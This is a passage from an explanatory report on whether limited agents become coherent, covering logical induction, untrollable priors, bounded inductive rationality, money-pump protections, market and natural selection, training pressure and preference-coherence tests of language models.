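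We value a trader's shares under every labelling of the sentences as true or false that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems found so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's net worth has a fixed lower limit across all days and all these labellings, but no upper limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

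This is a weaker demand than immunity to Dutch books, which would require logical omniscience, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The bettor who knew Fermat's theorem about primes could still make her 0.10 against a logical inductor, but she couldn't keep doing so forever. If she has an efficient method for producing pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, the inductor's prices must eventually conform to those implications, even for pairs whose proofs the theorem prover won't reach for years.

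### One trader at work

Suppose the reasoner prices both A and not-A at $0.45. A trader can buy one share of each for $0.90. Exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.10 whether or not A is true. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this every day, making unlimited gains without risking a loss, so the reasoner violates the logical induction criterion.

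Since orders have to change smoothly, we can let the trader buy more pairs when the gap is wider. If the sum of the two prices falls short of 1 by *g*, it buys *g* pairs and gains *g* on each, or *g*² in all. Its total gain is the sum of *g*² over all days, and the criterion requires this sum to be finite. A gap of 0.1 or more, or of any other fixed size, can therefore occur on only finitely many days, so the gap must shrink to zero. Another trader, which sells both sentences when their prices add up to more than 1, closes gaps in the other direction.

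However, a finite profit can be very large. A gap of 0.1 on each of the first million days would earn the trader $10,000, and the reasoner could still be a logical inductor if the gap closed afterwards.

### What the criterion guarantees

Similar arguments show that every price converges and that the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. If a price kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain $0.20 each time. In the limit, theorems have probability 1 and their negations 0, and if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

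An agent could eventually assign probability 1 to every theorem just by waiting for the proofs, so the more impressive guarantees concern the probabilities it assigns before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the last. A logical inductor learns the pattern, so by day *n* its probabilities for the three outputs on the *n*th input add up to nearly 1, with an error that tends to zero, even if nobody can finish running the program on that input for centuries. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the inductor's probability that such a digit is 7 approaches 1/10.

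On mathematical questions, strong agents can look more coherent than weak ones just because they know more answers. But a logical inductor's probabilities for the three outputs become coherent while the answer is still unknown.

The theory also partly answers how much an agent's confidence in a conjecture should rise after it checks the first million cases. If every case is provable, a logical inductor learns to expect the next case to hold. But if the conjecture is true and unprovable, the probability the inductor gives it stays below 1 however many cases it checks. Haim Gaifman suggested in 1964 that a good reasoner's confidence should approach certainty as the checked cases approach all cases. No computable method can do that and also have coherent beliefs in the limit.

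None of these results guarantees anything about a particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if we set all its prices to zero on day 23. In another of the paper's examples, the reasoner hasn't yet worked out how "and" applies to two sentences, and on day 17 it gives "X and Y" a probability of 0.12 but Y alone only 0.01. The usual formula for conditional probability then puts the probability of "X and Y" given Y at 1,200%. A bettor could sell the reasoner a share in "X and Y" for $0.12, buy a share in Y from it for $0.01, and be sure to gain at least $0.11.

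There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to approach 1. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every confidence level below 1, a day after which the price stays above that level. We could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while tracking its price. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If not, its price settles below 1, so it will be below one of those levels at some point after the computed day. This would decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, which logicians have shown no program can do.

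### Why no real agent could run it

The 2016 paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day *n*, it combines the orders of the first *n* traders in a list of all efficient traders, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to those with larger budgets. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders would gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true, and outputs those prices.

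A trader's place in the list affects how long it can keep winning. For the 20th trader, with a budget of $1, the proof rules out only gains above about $6 million. For the 40th, that limit is about a million times higher.

Each day's computation is enormous too. To stop traders from overspending, the algorithm considers every allowed way of assigning true or false to the basic sentences they have traded. With 50 basic sentences there can be 2⁵⁰ assignments, as many as the entries in the table of beliefs for the robot with 50 facts. The algorithm therefore needs far more computation than any real agent, weak or strong, could do. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, and they compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which has still influenced practical methods.

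### Taylor's reply

One objection to Taylor's claim that weak agents are far from Bayesian is that they could assign probabilities to mathematical facts they haven't worked out. In reply, Taylor points out that logical induction, one of the best theoretical models of belief with limited computation, becomes approximately Bayesian only over time. MIRI researchers tried and failed to recast it as ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner starts with fixed probabilities for mathematical statements and conditions on each theorem as it appears. Taylor says we should expect this failure if limited reasoners are not Bayesian from the start.

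Logical induction remains a standard model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way for programs to predict each other. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate gets a yes or no from its proof search, but a logical inductor can assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search is still running.

But the criterion doesn't imply that a logical inductor is incoherent early on. Changing its prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion, so if somebody replaced its prices for the first million days with perfectly coherent ones, it would still be a logical inductor. The early incoherence is a property of particular algorithms, and the theory leaves open whether a better one could avoid most of it.

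A Bayesian version of logical induction may still exist, though none has been found. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how their algorithm revises its beliefs from day to day, and they leave open the possibility of a more principled account. Logical inductors are already Bayesian in one respect. Conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on an extra axiom produces a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added.

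Taylor makes a separate case against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the "Argument from Logical Induction". Two logical inductors can end up with different probabilities for a statement that arithmetic doesn't settle. These opinions resemble final goals in that further thought need not bring the inductors into agreement. But each inductor also revises them as it thinks, to fit its other beliefs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements arithmetic leaves open. Taylor concludes that a logical inductor doesn't divide neatly into a part that converges and a part that reflection doesn't change. If its language included a symbol for utility, it would also revise its opinions about what is valuable.

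That would happen to an agent that stored its goals as sentences in the market. An agent could instead keep a fixed utility function outside the market and use the prices only to judge facts. Taylor doubts that this separation would last in a very capable system, but logical induction doesn't support that doubt, because it is a theory of belief and doesn't specify where an agent keeps its goals.

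### A prior that nobody can troll

Bayesian updating on theorems is vulnerable to what Demski calls trolling. Suppose an agent gives Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a probability of 0.5. It also gives some difficult theorem T a probability of 0.5, whether or not the conjecture is true. A teacher who has proved T can truthfully tell the agent, "If Goldbach's conjecture is true, so is T." This rules out the case where the conjecture is true and T is false, which had a probability of 0.25. The conjecture's probability falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. With a second theorem like T, the teacher can lower it to 1/5. The teacher can also truthfully raise it again by saying, "If Goldbach's conjecture is false, then V is true", where V is another theorem.

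The teacher can always find another suitable theorem. If the agent gave every theorem of arithmetic a probability above 0.5, it would give every sentence that arithmetic refutes a probability below 0.5. Its probabilities would then separate the two sets, which no program can do. A teacher who says only true things can therefore drive a computable Bayesian's confidence up and down forever, whereas a logical inductor's confidence must settle.

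Sam Eisenstat found a way to avoid this problem, which Demski described in the 2018 post "An Untrollable Mathematician". Eisenstat's agent conditions on having *heard* a sentence, not just on its being true. It assumes that a random process picks the sentences it hears. Each sentence has a fixed chance of being picked next, but the process skips any that contradict earlier ones. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture and its negation each have a 0.001 chance of being picked. As long as what the agent has heard leaves the question open, the next sentence has at least a 0.001 chance of being the conjecture. The conjecture's probability therefore can't fall below 0.001, and by the same reasoning it can't rise above 0.999. The post also shows that the agent's beliefs converge to a coherent distribution, so no choice of theorems can make them swing forever.

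Eisenstat's prior therefore achieves convergence through real Bayesian updating, but it lacks logical induction's guarantee of learning patterns ahead of proof. Apart from avoiding contradictions, the imagined process doesn't take into account how sentences are related, so learning that a program output 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first million inputs gives the agent little reason to expect one of those outputs on the next. This weakens Taylor's reply without refuting it, since the Bayesian method that converges is a poor learner. The method is also no easier for a weak agent to use, because avoiding every contradiction among long sentences is as hard as 3-SAT.

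### Probabilities as the best available guesses

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, develops another Bayesian-style account that doesn't use a market or a theorem prover. It considers many questions of the same kind, such as whether a randomly chosen large number is the product of exactly two primes. An estimator is a program that answers each question with a number, and its error is the squared difference between that number and the correct answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. An efficient estimator is optimal if no other efficient program has a noticeably lower average error as the questions get larger.

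Scoring the rain forecaster in the same way shows why this leads towards coherence. If it rains, the forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain have a total squared error of 0.41. If it stays dry, the total is 0.61. Lowering both forecasts by 0.05 makes them coherent and reduces the error in either case, to 0.405 if it rains and 0.605 if it stays dry. The correction takes only one addition and a couple of subtractions. An efficient estimator that kept making this mistake by a fixed amount would therefore not be optimal, because the same program with the correction added would have lower error.

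Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators satisfy counterparts of several rules of probability, approximately and on average, including rules for adding expected values and for conditioning. The result applies only to the best efficient estimators, but it gives a reason to expect coherence that doesn't depend on bettors. It also suggests that weak agents could avoid the simplest kinds of incoherence, since the corrections take little computation once an agent has noticed how the questions are related.

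### From beliefs to choices

Having a logical inductor choose the action with the highest expected utility according to its prices can leave it with wrong beliefs about the actions it avoids, because its market learns only from settled bets. If the prices imply that the left-hand door leads to disaster, the agent always takes the right-hand one, so bets that the left-hand door is safe are never settled, even if they are correct.

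Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, deal with this by making the agent test its options. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

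- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent follows its advice again and again, and rejects it only if its rewards on those tests fall further and further short of its promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure payment of *x* dollars, where *x* varies between 0 and 1, or a ticket that pays $1 if some remote binary digit of pi is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*. The payment always matches the promise, so after some point the agent's estimate can't be lower than *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises $0.49. If nothing the agent can compute predicts the digits, the ticket pays $0.50 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent can't go on estimating less than $0.49.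 The same argument works for any promise below $0.50, so in the limit the agent has to estimate at least $0.50 or *x*, whichever is higher.

Since it is not allowed to overestimate on average, it also has to earn that much, which it can do only by taking the ticket in almost all rounds where *x* is below $0.50 and the payment in almost all rounds where *x* is above $0.50. If *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, this earns an average of $0.625 a round. Always taking the ticket, or always taking the payment, earns an average of $0.50.

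An agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money, but it eventually gets another chance because it receives a small allowance that shrinks over time while the total paid out grows without limit.

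The agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, one of them could predict the agent's choice each time, recommend a different option and promise the highest possible reward for it. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would break the second condition. Even a very capable agent can therefore be rational in this sense only relative to hypotheses that use less computation than it does.

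### How close such agents come to expected utility

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option in each round guarantees some reward, and the agent could find this out efficiently, then the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit. If the options are lotteries whose expected rewards are easy to compute, it comes to choose the one with the highest expected reward in almost all rounds. It does the same when payments depend on facts like the digits of pi, if those facts look random to the agent.

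The agents can also handle some decisions that standard theory can't. Suppose one option pays $0.50, and the other pays $1 only if the agent's own program would choose the $0.50. An agent that knew everything about its program would know which option it was going to take and would then prefer the other, so no such agent can make the best choice. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the $0.50 nearly every time.

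Some pairs of these agents learn to cooperate in nearly every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about its reward in the current round. In this game, each player gets more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Game theorists therefore expect expected-utility maximizers who care only about the current round to betray each other.

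The agents maximize expected utility when the expected rewards are easy to compute, even though they aren't built to do so. This is limited evidence about preferences, because the theory assumes from the start that every result has a numerical reward. An agent that has no preference between a painting and a box of letters, but doesn't value them equally either, couldn't enter the auction. So the theory can't show that limited agents will come to have VNM preferences unless they already have something like them.

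The criterion also allows more losses than logical induction does. An agent could throw away a dollar in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would lose $1,000 in the first million rounds, and its total loss would grow without limit. Its average loss per round would still shrink to zero, and the theorems concern only averages. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the criterion could be strengthened so that the agent's estimates also fit together as a logical inductor's prices do.

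### Days of thought and capability

These theories can help with the question of weak and strong agents only if their early days represent weak agents and their later days strong ones. The logical induction algorithm partly supports this reading, because the reasoner uses more computation and takes more traders into account every day. But it also has a longer list of theorems and more experience, so a later day doesn't represent a cleverer agent in the same situation. A logical inductor also has no goals of its own, which makes it hard to say how capable it is.

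The theorems don't guarantee that coherence improves from one day to the next, so a logical inductor may be less coherent on day 1,000 than on day 10. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computation can do, and no usable estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task. We therefore can't use the theory to work out how incoherent an agent with the computation of a worm, a person or a data centre has to be.

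We could represent capability by the strength of the traders instead. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a stricter limit on the traders' computing time would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster. These inductors would miss patterns that only slower traders could find. But the trader that profits from mispriced pairs of A and not-A only has to read two prices and subtract, so it would stay in the market even under a very strict limit, and the prices of A and not-A would still come to add up to 1.

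On this second reading, a weak agent can become coherent about simple relationships given enough time, and a strong agent differs mainly in respecting more complicated ones. Coherence then depends on experience as well as capability, so a weak agent that has spent a long time on a few kinds of question could be more coherent about them than a strong agent that is new to them.

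## Whether exploitation, selection and training remove incoherence

A logical inductor faces traders that profit from any mistake it keeps making, and its algorithm changes its prices in response. Other agents may have no such mechanism. A person can keep cyclic preferences for life if nobody exploits them, or if the resulting losses never lead the person to change.

Grace describes three ways in which possible losses could make agents more coherent. An agent might reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it might make later versions more coherent, or more coherent rivals might displace it. None of this requires anyone to know decision theory, because losses can change how people and companies act and which agents natural selection favors, even if no one understands what caused the losses.

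Self-reform demands the most of the agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly these conditions for it:

- The agent can detect the incoherence, which may be hard if it lies in the relationships among many preferences.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
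- The agent can change its own preferences.

An exploited agent will not necessarily want to remove the incoherence in its preferences. The pizza customer, who approved of each of the three swaps, might conclude that paying a cent to get the same slice back was a good deal because it was the sum of three good deals.

Grace thinks the pressure towards coherence is real but doesn't know how strong it is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais example after hundreds of thousands of years, so it can't have been very strong for them. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to machines, because how hard it is to become coherent depends on how an agent works, and computers have already done things that took humans that long.

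### Agents that are hard to exploit

An agent can be incoherent without being exploitable, in which case exploitation puts no pressure on it to become coherent. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, prove that an agent can be invulnerable to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. The agent can also be "maximally opportunist", meaning roughly that it takes the chances for gain that come its way. Opportunism implies that the agent ranks its options consistently and obeys the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom, only if two further conditions hold.

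Imagine a pizza customer who never pays to swap toppings, always accepts free money, and otherwise picks toppings on a whim. Their choices may form a cycle, or change when a new topping appears on the menu, but no series of offers can make them lose money. However, they miss out on toppings that would have been worth paying for.

Real people seem to protect themselves in much the same way. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that outside the laboratory, obvious money pumps are usually confidence tricks. People probably avoid these more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by having consistent preferences. A weak agent can follow such a rule without the foresight or memory that more sophisticated escapes from money pumps require.

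Competition among exploiters can also protect the people they would exploit. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) study consumers whose preferences change over time and who may mispredict those changes. They prove that in a competitive market, no such consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example that we can describe in terms of food. A woman has 3 portions for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Today she ranks plans by

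ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on each day. She therefore wants equal amounts on the second and third days, and expects to go on wanting this. But on the second day she ranks plans by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, and wants to eat twice as much that day as on the next. The table shows her portions for the three days if she trades with a single seller, who offers her plans that she considers just good enough to accept, and if she trades with competing sellers.

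| | Single seller | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single seller keeps about a third of a portion, and the buyer eats less every day than she would have without trading. Competing sellers undercut one another until they trade a portion on one day for exactly one portion on another, so after changing her mind she ends up with the same portions she started with. The single seller also couldn't exploit her if she knew in advance how her preferences would change.

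Competition can still leave her worse off. If she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 portions, competitive trading again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. She has lost no food, but the final plan is worse than the original by her preferences on each of the three days. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), which gives an earlier version of the proof, also assumes that trading is free. If trading has a cost, she can lose food even in a competitive market, though only if she is wrong about her own future behaviour.

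This protection makes weak agents less likely to become coherent, because a consumer who loses nothing by being inconsistent has no reason to change. Exploiters may not want their victims to learn either. In another of Laibson's examples, a bank offers cheap accounts and makes its money from fees that careless customers don't foresee. A rival could explain these fees and charge openly for its own account, but customers who understood the explanation would do better to keep the cheap account and avoid the fees, so neither bank gains by teaching them.

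### What people learn from losing money

Experimenters have exploited people on purpose to see whether they change. Most of these experiments use preference reversals, in which someone's choice between two bets conflicts with the prices they put on them. Loomes and colleagues used an 81% chance of £4 and a 19% chance of £18. Many people choose the likelier prize but put a higher price on the long shot. If one of them prices the long shot at £4 and the likelier prize at £3, an exploiter can sell them the long shot for £4, let them swap it for the likelier prize, and buy that back for £3.

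The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, who discovered the effect, recorded a conversation with a participant who lost 149 points in this way. The participant laughed, saw that the experimenter could repeat the trick indefinitely, and agreed that the answers didn't fit together, but was not yet motivated to change them. Asked whether they still wanted to keep all their answers, they said they would have to think a lot more.

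Repeated losses of real money seem to be more persuasive. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants carry out the losing trades whenever their answers were inconsistent. Loomes and colleagues report that the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets.

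*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that the lesson carried over even to hypothetical choices that no one could exploit, including choices about the chance of seeing a grizzly bear. But people stopped reversing their preferences mostly by lowering the prices they put on long shots. Later work by Cherry and Shogren found that people also lowered their prices for unlikely prizes in other settings. They may therefore have learned not to overprice long shots rather than to be consistent in general, and someone who learned only this could still have cyclic preferences about other things, such as pizza.

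People rarely learn even that lesson so directly in ordinary markets. Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell the two bets in auctions, each repeated for six rounds, with no one exploiting individual mistakes. The students then chose between the bets. Based on their first-round asking prices, 49 students reversed their preferences in the usual direction and 10 in the opposite direction. Based on their sixth-round asking prices, the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total rose slightly, from 59 to 61.

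The auctions suggest why mistakes can survive. Suppose a buyer bids £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to them, and the other bids determine the price. The mistake loses money only if the price falls between £3 and £5. At £4, the buyer overpays and has a reason to bid less next time. At £2, the buyer still gets a bargain, and at £6, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing.

People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but this inconsistency did shrink over the six rounds of these auctions. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) found the same pattern in real marketplaces, including one for sports cards. People with more trading experience behaved more as standard theory predicts, and an experiment suggested that the experience itself was a significant cause. However, a money pump can't exploit a reluctance to trade. Someone who won't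 swap a mug for a pen, or a pen for a mug, misses possible gains but can't lose money in a cycle of trades. Experienced traders may instead have learned to stop missing good deals.

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested whether trading experience carries over to very different choices. At sports-card shows in a shopping mall, they gave young people aged 6 to 18 the same sort of test, with juice and crisps, that Harbaugh and colleagues had given to children. Of those who traded cards, 66% made choices that fit some utility function, compared with 34% of those who didn't trade.

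More consistent children may be more likely to become traders. To test this, List and Millimet gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards, depending on the hour they took part, and retested whoever came back seven months later. Those who had received cards and traded them averaged 2.85 contradictions, compared with 3.78 for those who had received none and stayed out of the market. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). After adjusting for other factors, List and Millimet concluded that trading does improve consistency, and the published version, with more than 800 participants, reaches the same conclusion. But the random gifts provide the best evidence on whether trading causes the improvement, and on their own they don't settle the question.

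The same researchers also ran markets in which every buyer had made inconsistent choices. These markets worked well overall, and prices soon settled where standard theory predicts, but more of the gains went to the sellers. Either the buyers' inconsistency or the inexperience that came with it reduced their share.

### Markets that select for accurate beliefs

Even if people learn nothing from their losses, the losses may leave them with too little money to affect the market. According to the market selection hypothesis, markets weed out irrational traders in this way. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on how patient they are and what they believe.

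The reason is that people keep trading until no further trade could benefit both sides. Suppose Ann and Ben bet on the weather every day, and let u′(c) be the value to each of them of one more pound when they are spending c. After t days, efficient trading requires

u′(Ben's spending) / u′(Ann's spending) = K × (βₐ/β_b)ᵗ × Pₐ/P_b,

where K is a constant, each β measures how much that person values tomorrow compared with today, and each P is the probability they originally gave to the weather that actually occurred.

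Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 each day. Ann believes this, but Ben believes it is 0.5. After 1,000 days, 600 of them wet, Pₐ/P_b, the ratio of the probabilities Ann and Ben gave to that sequence of weather, is about 560 million. If they are equally patient, the value of an extra pound to Ben, relative to its value to Ann, has risen by the same factor, which can happen only if Ben has almost nothing left. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to spending, Ben's spending has fallen by a factor of 560 million relative to Ann's. If it is inversely proportional to the square of spending, the factor is about 24,000. Their attitudes to risk affect how fast Ben's spending falls relative to Ann's, but the ratio approaches zero in either case.

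Ben is perfectly coherent, since he has Bayesian beliefs and maximizes expected utility, but coherence alone isn't enough for him to survive. Accuracy alone might not be enough for Ann either. Ben's mistake costs him about 2% a day in this formula, so if his patience factor were more than about 2% higher than Ann's, he would survive and she would vanish.

Among people who learn by conditioning on evidence and whose hypotheses include the truth, those with fewer unknowns to learn about do better in the market. This could help a weak agent that considers only a few possibilities, provided the truth is one of them.

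These results give little support to the view that markets select for VNM preferences, because everyone in the model already has such preferences. If people can't trade claims on every event, even the result about beliefs can fail, and attitudes to risk can matter for survival. Blume and Easley later show that their earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

### What evolution favours

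Natural selection can make a creature more coherent even if the creature can't detect its own mistakes or change its preferences. A bacterium that often swam in wasteful circles would leave fewer descendants, and a mutation that stopped the circling would spread. This could make a very simple agent efficient at the few things it does often. But selection favours behaviour that leaves more descendants, which is not always the behaviour that maximises expected utility.

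The economist Arthur Robson showed in 1996 that the difference depends on whether creatures share the same luck. Suppose each member of some type has an equal chance of leaving 3 offspring or an average of 0.25. If the risks are independent, about half of a large population does well each generation, and the population grows by a factor of 1.625. If everyone shares the same risk, such as the weather, the population triples in good generations and falls to a quarter in bad ones. One good generation and one bad one multiply it by 0.75, so over time it shrinks by about 13% per generation.

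Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, so an agent that maximized the expected utility of its own number of offspring would value the two gambles equally. But selection favours creatures that avoid the shared risk and accept the independent one.

Shared luck can also favour creatures that choose at random. Suppose there is a safe alternative that always leaves exactly one offspring.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Long-run growth per generation |
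|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays safe | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Always gambles | 3 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Each individual tosses its own coin | 2 | 0.625 | 1.12 |

The coin-tossers outgrow both of the others. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two options can never be better than both of them, so this pattern violates the independence axiom. Some desert plants do something similar by producing seeds that don't all germinate in the same year. Biologists can often restore expected utility by counting each creature's offspring as a share of the whole population's, but the outcome then includes how the rest of the population fared.

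Selection can also favour intransitive choices, as the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007. Suppose a bird needs three items of food by nightfall and has time for one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon. A hedge yields one item with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1. A pond yields two items with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. A field yields three with probability 0.2 and otherwise none. Each day the bird can reach only two of these places, but it can visit either one on each trip.

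| Places within reach | Chance of surviving, by place visited first |
|---|---|
| Hedge and pond | Hedge 82%, pond 80% |
| Pond and field | Pond 68%, field 36% |
| Field and hedge | Field 36%, hedge 28% |

The bird should start with the hedge rather than the pond, the pond rather than the field, and the field rather than the hedge. The hedge is a good start if the pond can supply the other two items in the afternoon, but a poor one if the alternative is the field. The bird's preference for surviving is consistent throughout. Selection would act against a bird that ranked the three places in a fixed order and always started with the higher-ranked of the two available.

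Thinking uses energy. In a 2026 online debate about the philosopher Nick Land's idea that selection ultimately favours ever more intelligence, one participant replied that selection therefore works against long deliberation and detailed models of the world, so a fairly simple mind can outcompete a cleverer one. On this view, the energy needed for thinking helps explain why animals are not closer to having VNM preferences. Others replied that thinking also brings in resources, and that humans, who think the most, have taken control of more of the Earth's resources than any other species.

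Both sides can be right, because selection should favour more thinking only while its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. But a mind that uses few resources can still be coherent. The participant who stressed how many resources thinking uses imagined self-copying space probes with barely enough intelligence to spread, which might want only to spread fast and use up the available energy. A creature with goals that simple needs very little thinking to be consistent. Limited resources for thinking are a bigger obstacle for creatures that have to balance several goals, like the jays that weighed food against danger.

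### What a training signal penalizes

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better. Training discourages an inconsistency only if it lowers the score. If a game-playing program wastes time moving a piece back and forth and loses games as a result, training will discourage the loop, even if the program doesn't notice it.

It is less clear that training makes forecasts coherent. If training penalizes squared error, a system that forecasts 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain is under some pressure to correct this, but the correction reduces the penalty by only 0.005. If it rains, the system's penalty is 0.41, whereas forecasts of 1 for rain and 0 for no rain would have had no penalty. Such training mainly rewards knowledge, so a system could improve its score greatly while remaining slightly incoherent.

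A signal that scores each output separately can miss contradictions between them. A system might recommend Cardiff over Bangkok to one user, Bangkok over Amsterdam to another, and Amsterdam over Cardiff to a third. If each user is satisfied, the contradiction doesn't lower any score. If the system learns from human judgments that form a cycle like the company board's, copying them can even raise its score. Many developers first fit a numerical score to each possible answer, then train the system to produce answers with high scores. These scores can't form a cycle, so this removes some contradictions from the target, but the trained system may still pursue that target inconsistently.

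Training also gives no direct feedback about situations that never arise in it, so a system that has never encountered a swindler may have preferences that a swindler could exploit. A preferential gap also doesn't lower the system's score if either option would satisfy the trainer.

Conversely, training can penalize coherent behaviour. In Grace's example, an AI assistant values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, but if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the assistant then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have wasted money. The owner therefore has a reason to change the assistant. As AI Impacts observes, pressure from an agent's makers moves it towards their preferences, which makes it more coherent only to the extent that theirs are coherent.

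Some writers on AI therefore expect training to produce systems with many habits, each triggered by the contexts in which it used to score well, rather than a single utility function. Others reply that a sufficiently capable system would notice that its habits interfere with one another and resolve the conflicts. To do this, the system would have to be able to change itself and want to. An agent whose values shift with the situation might see adopting a fixed utility function as a loss.

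### Whether the pressure grows with capability

A more capable agent is better at finding contradictions in its own preferences, and often has more reason to look for them. If a household spends £5,000 a year on food and wastes 0.1% of it through inconsistent choices, it loses £5, which isn't worth an evening's thought. A program that wastes the same share of a £1 billion budget loses £1 million, enough to pay for a lot of computation. This incentive comes from the size of the budget, but capable agents tend to end up in charge of larger budgets.

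Exploitation may put less pressure on an agent to become coherent as the agent grows more capable. An exploiter has to find an incoherence before profiting from it, which is harder when the agent is more capable than those around it. The agent also gets better at planning ahead to avoid money pumps. The pressure stays high only if its rivals improve as well.

Whether selection and training remove a mistake depends mainly on how often it recurs and how much harm it does each time. A worm makes the same few feeding choices throughout its life, as its ancestors did for millions of generations, so selection has had many chances to correct them. A capable agent may face a choice that nobody has faced before and never face it again. If it chooses badly, the loss may not improve any later agent. For such choices, the agent has to rely on its own ability to check whether they are consistent with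 each other.

The argument that pressure to remove incoherence grows with capability is therefore strongest for agents that can rewrite themselves. Many people can see the conflict in the Allais choices once someone points it out and can correct a particular answer, but they can't edit whatever in their brains makes both answers attractive. A program with access to its own code might be able to remove the conflict, if it understood the code well enough to do so without damaging something it valued more.

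## What tests of AI models show

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers release them in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Larger models in a family are usually more capable, though a new small model can outperform an old large one. Researchers can ask models of different sizes the same questions, and can repeat a question in separate sessions that share no memory. In contrast, experimenters can't give a worm and a person the same choice, and a person who faces a choice twenty times may remember the earlier answers.

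### Choices between possible events

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible events they would prefer, drawing the events from a set of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent.

To see whether one utility function could account for a model's answers, they gave each event x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ. They then supposed that the model chooses x over y with probability

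Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, it is about 84%.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles also became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random between the options in each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A small model with a high rate may therefore be answering almost at random, rather than acting on stable preferences that form a cycle.

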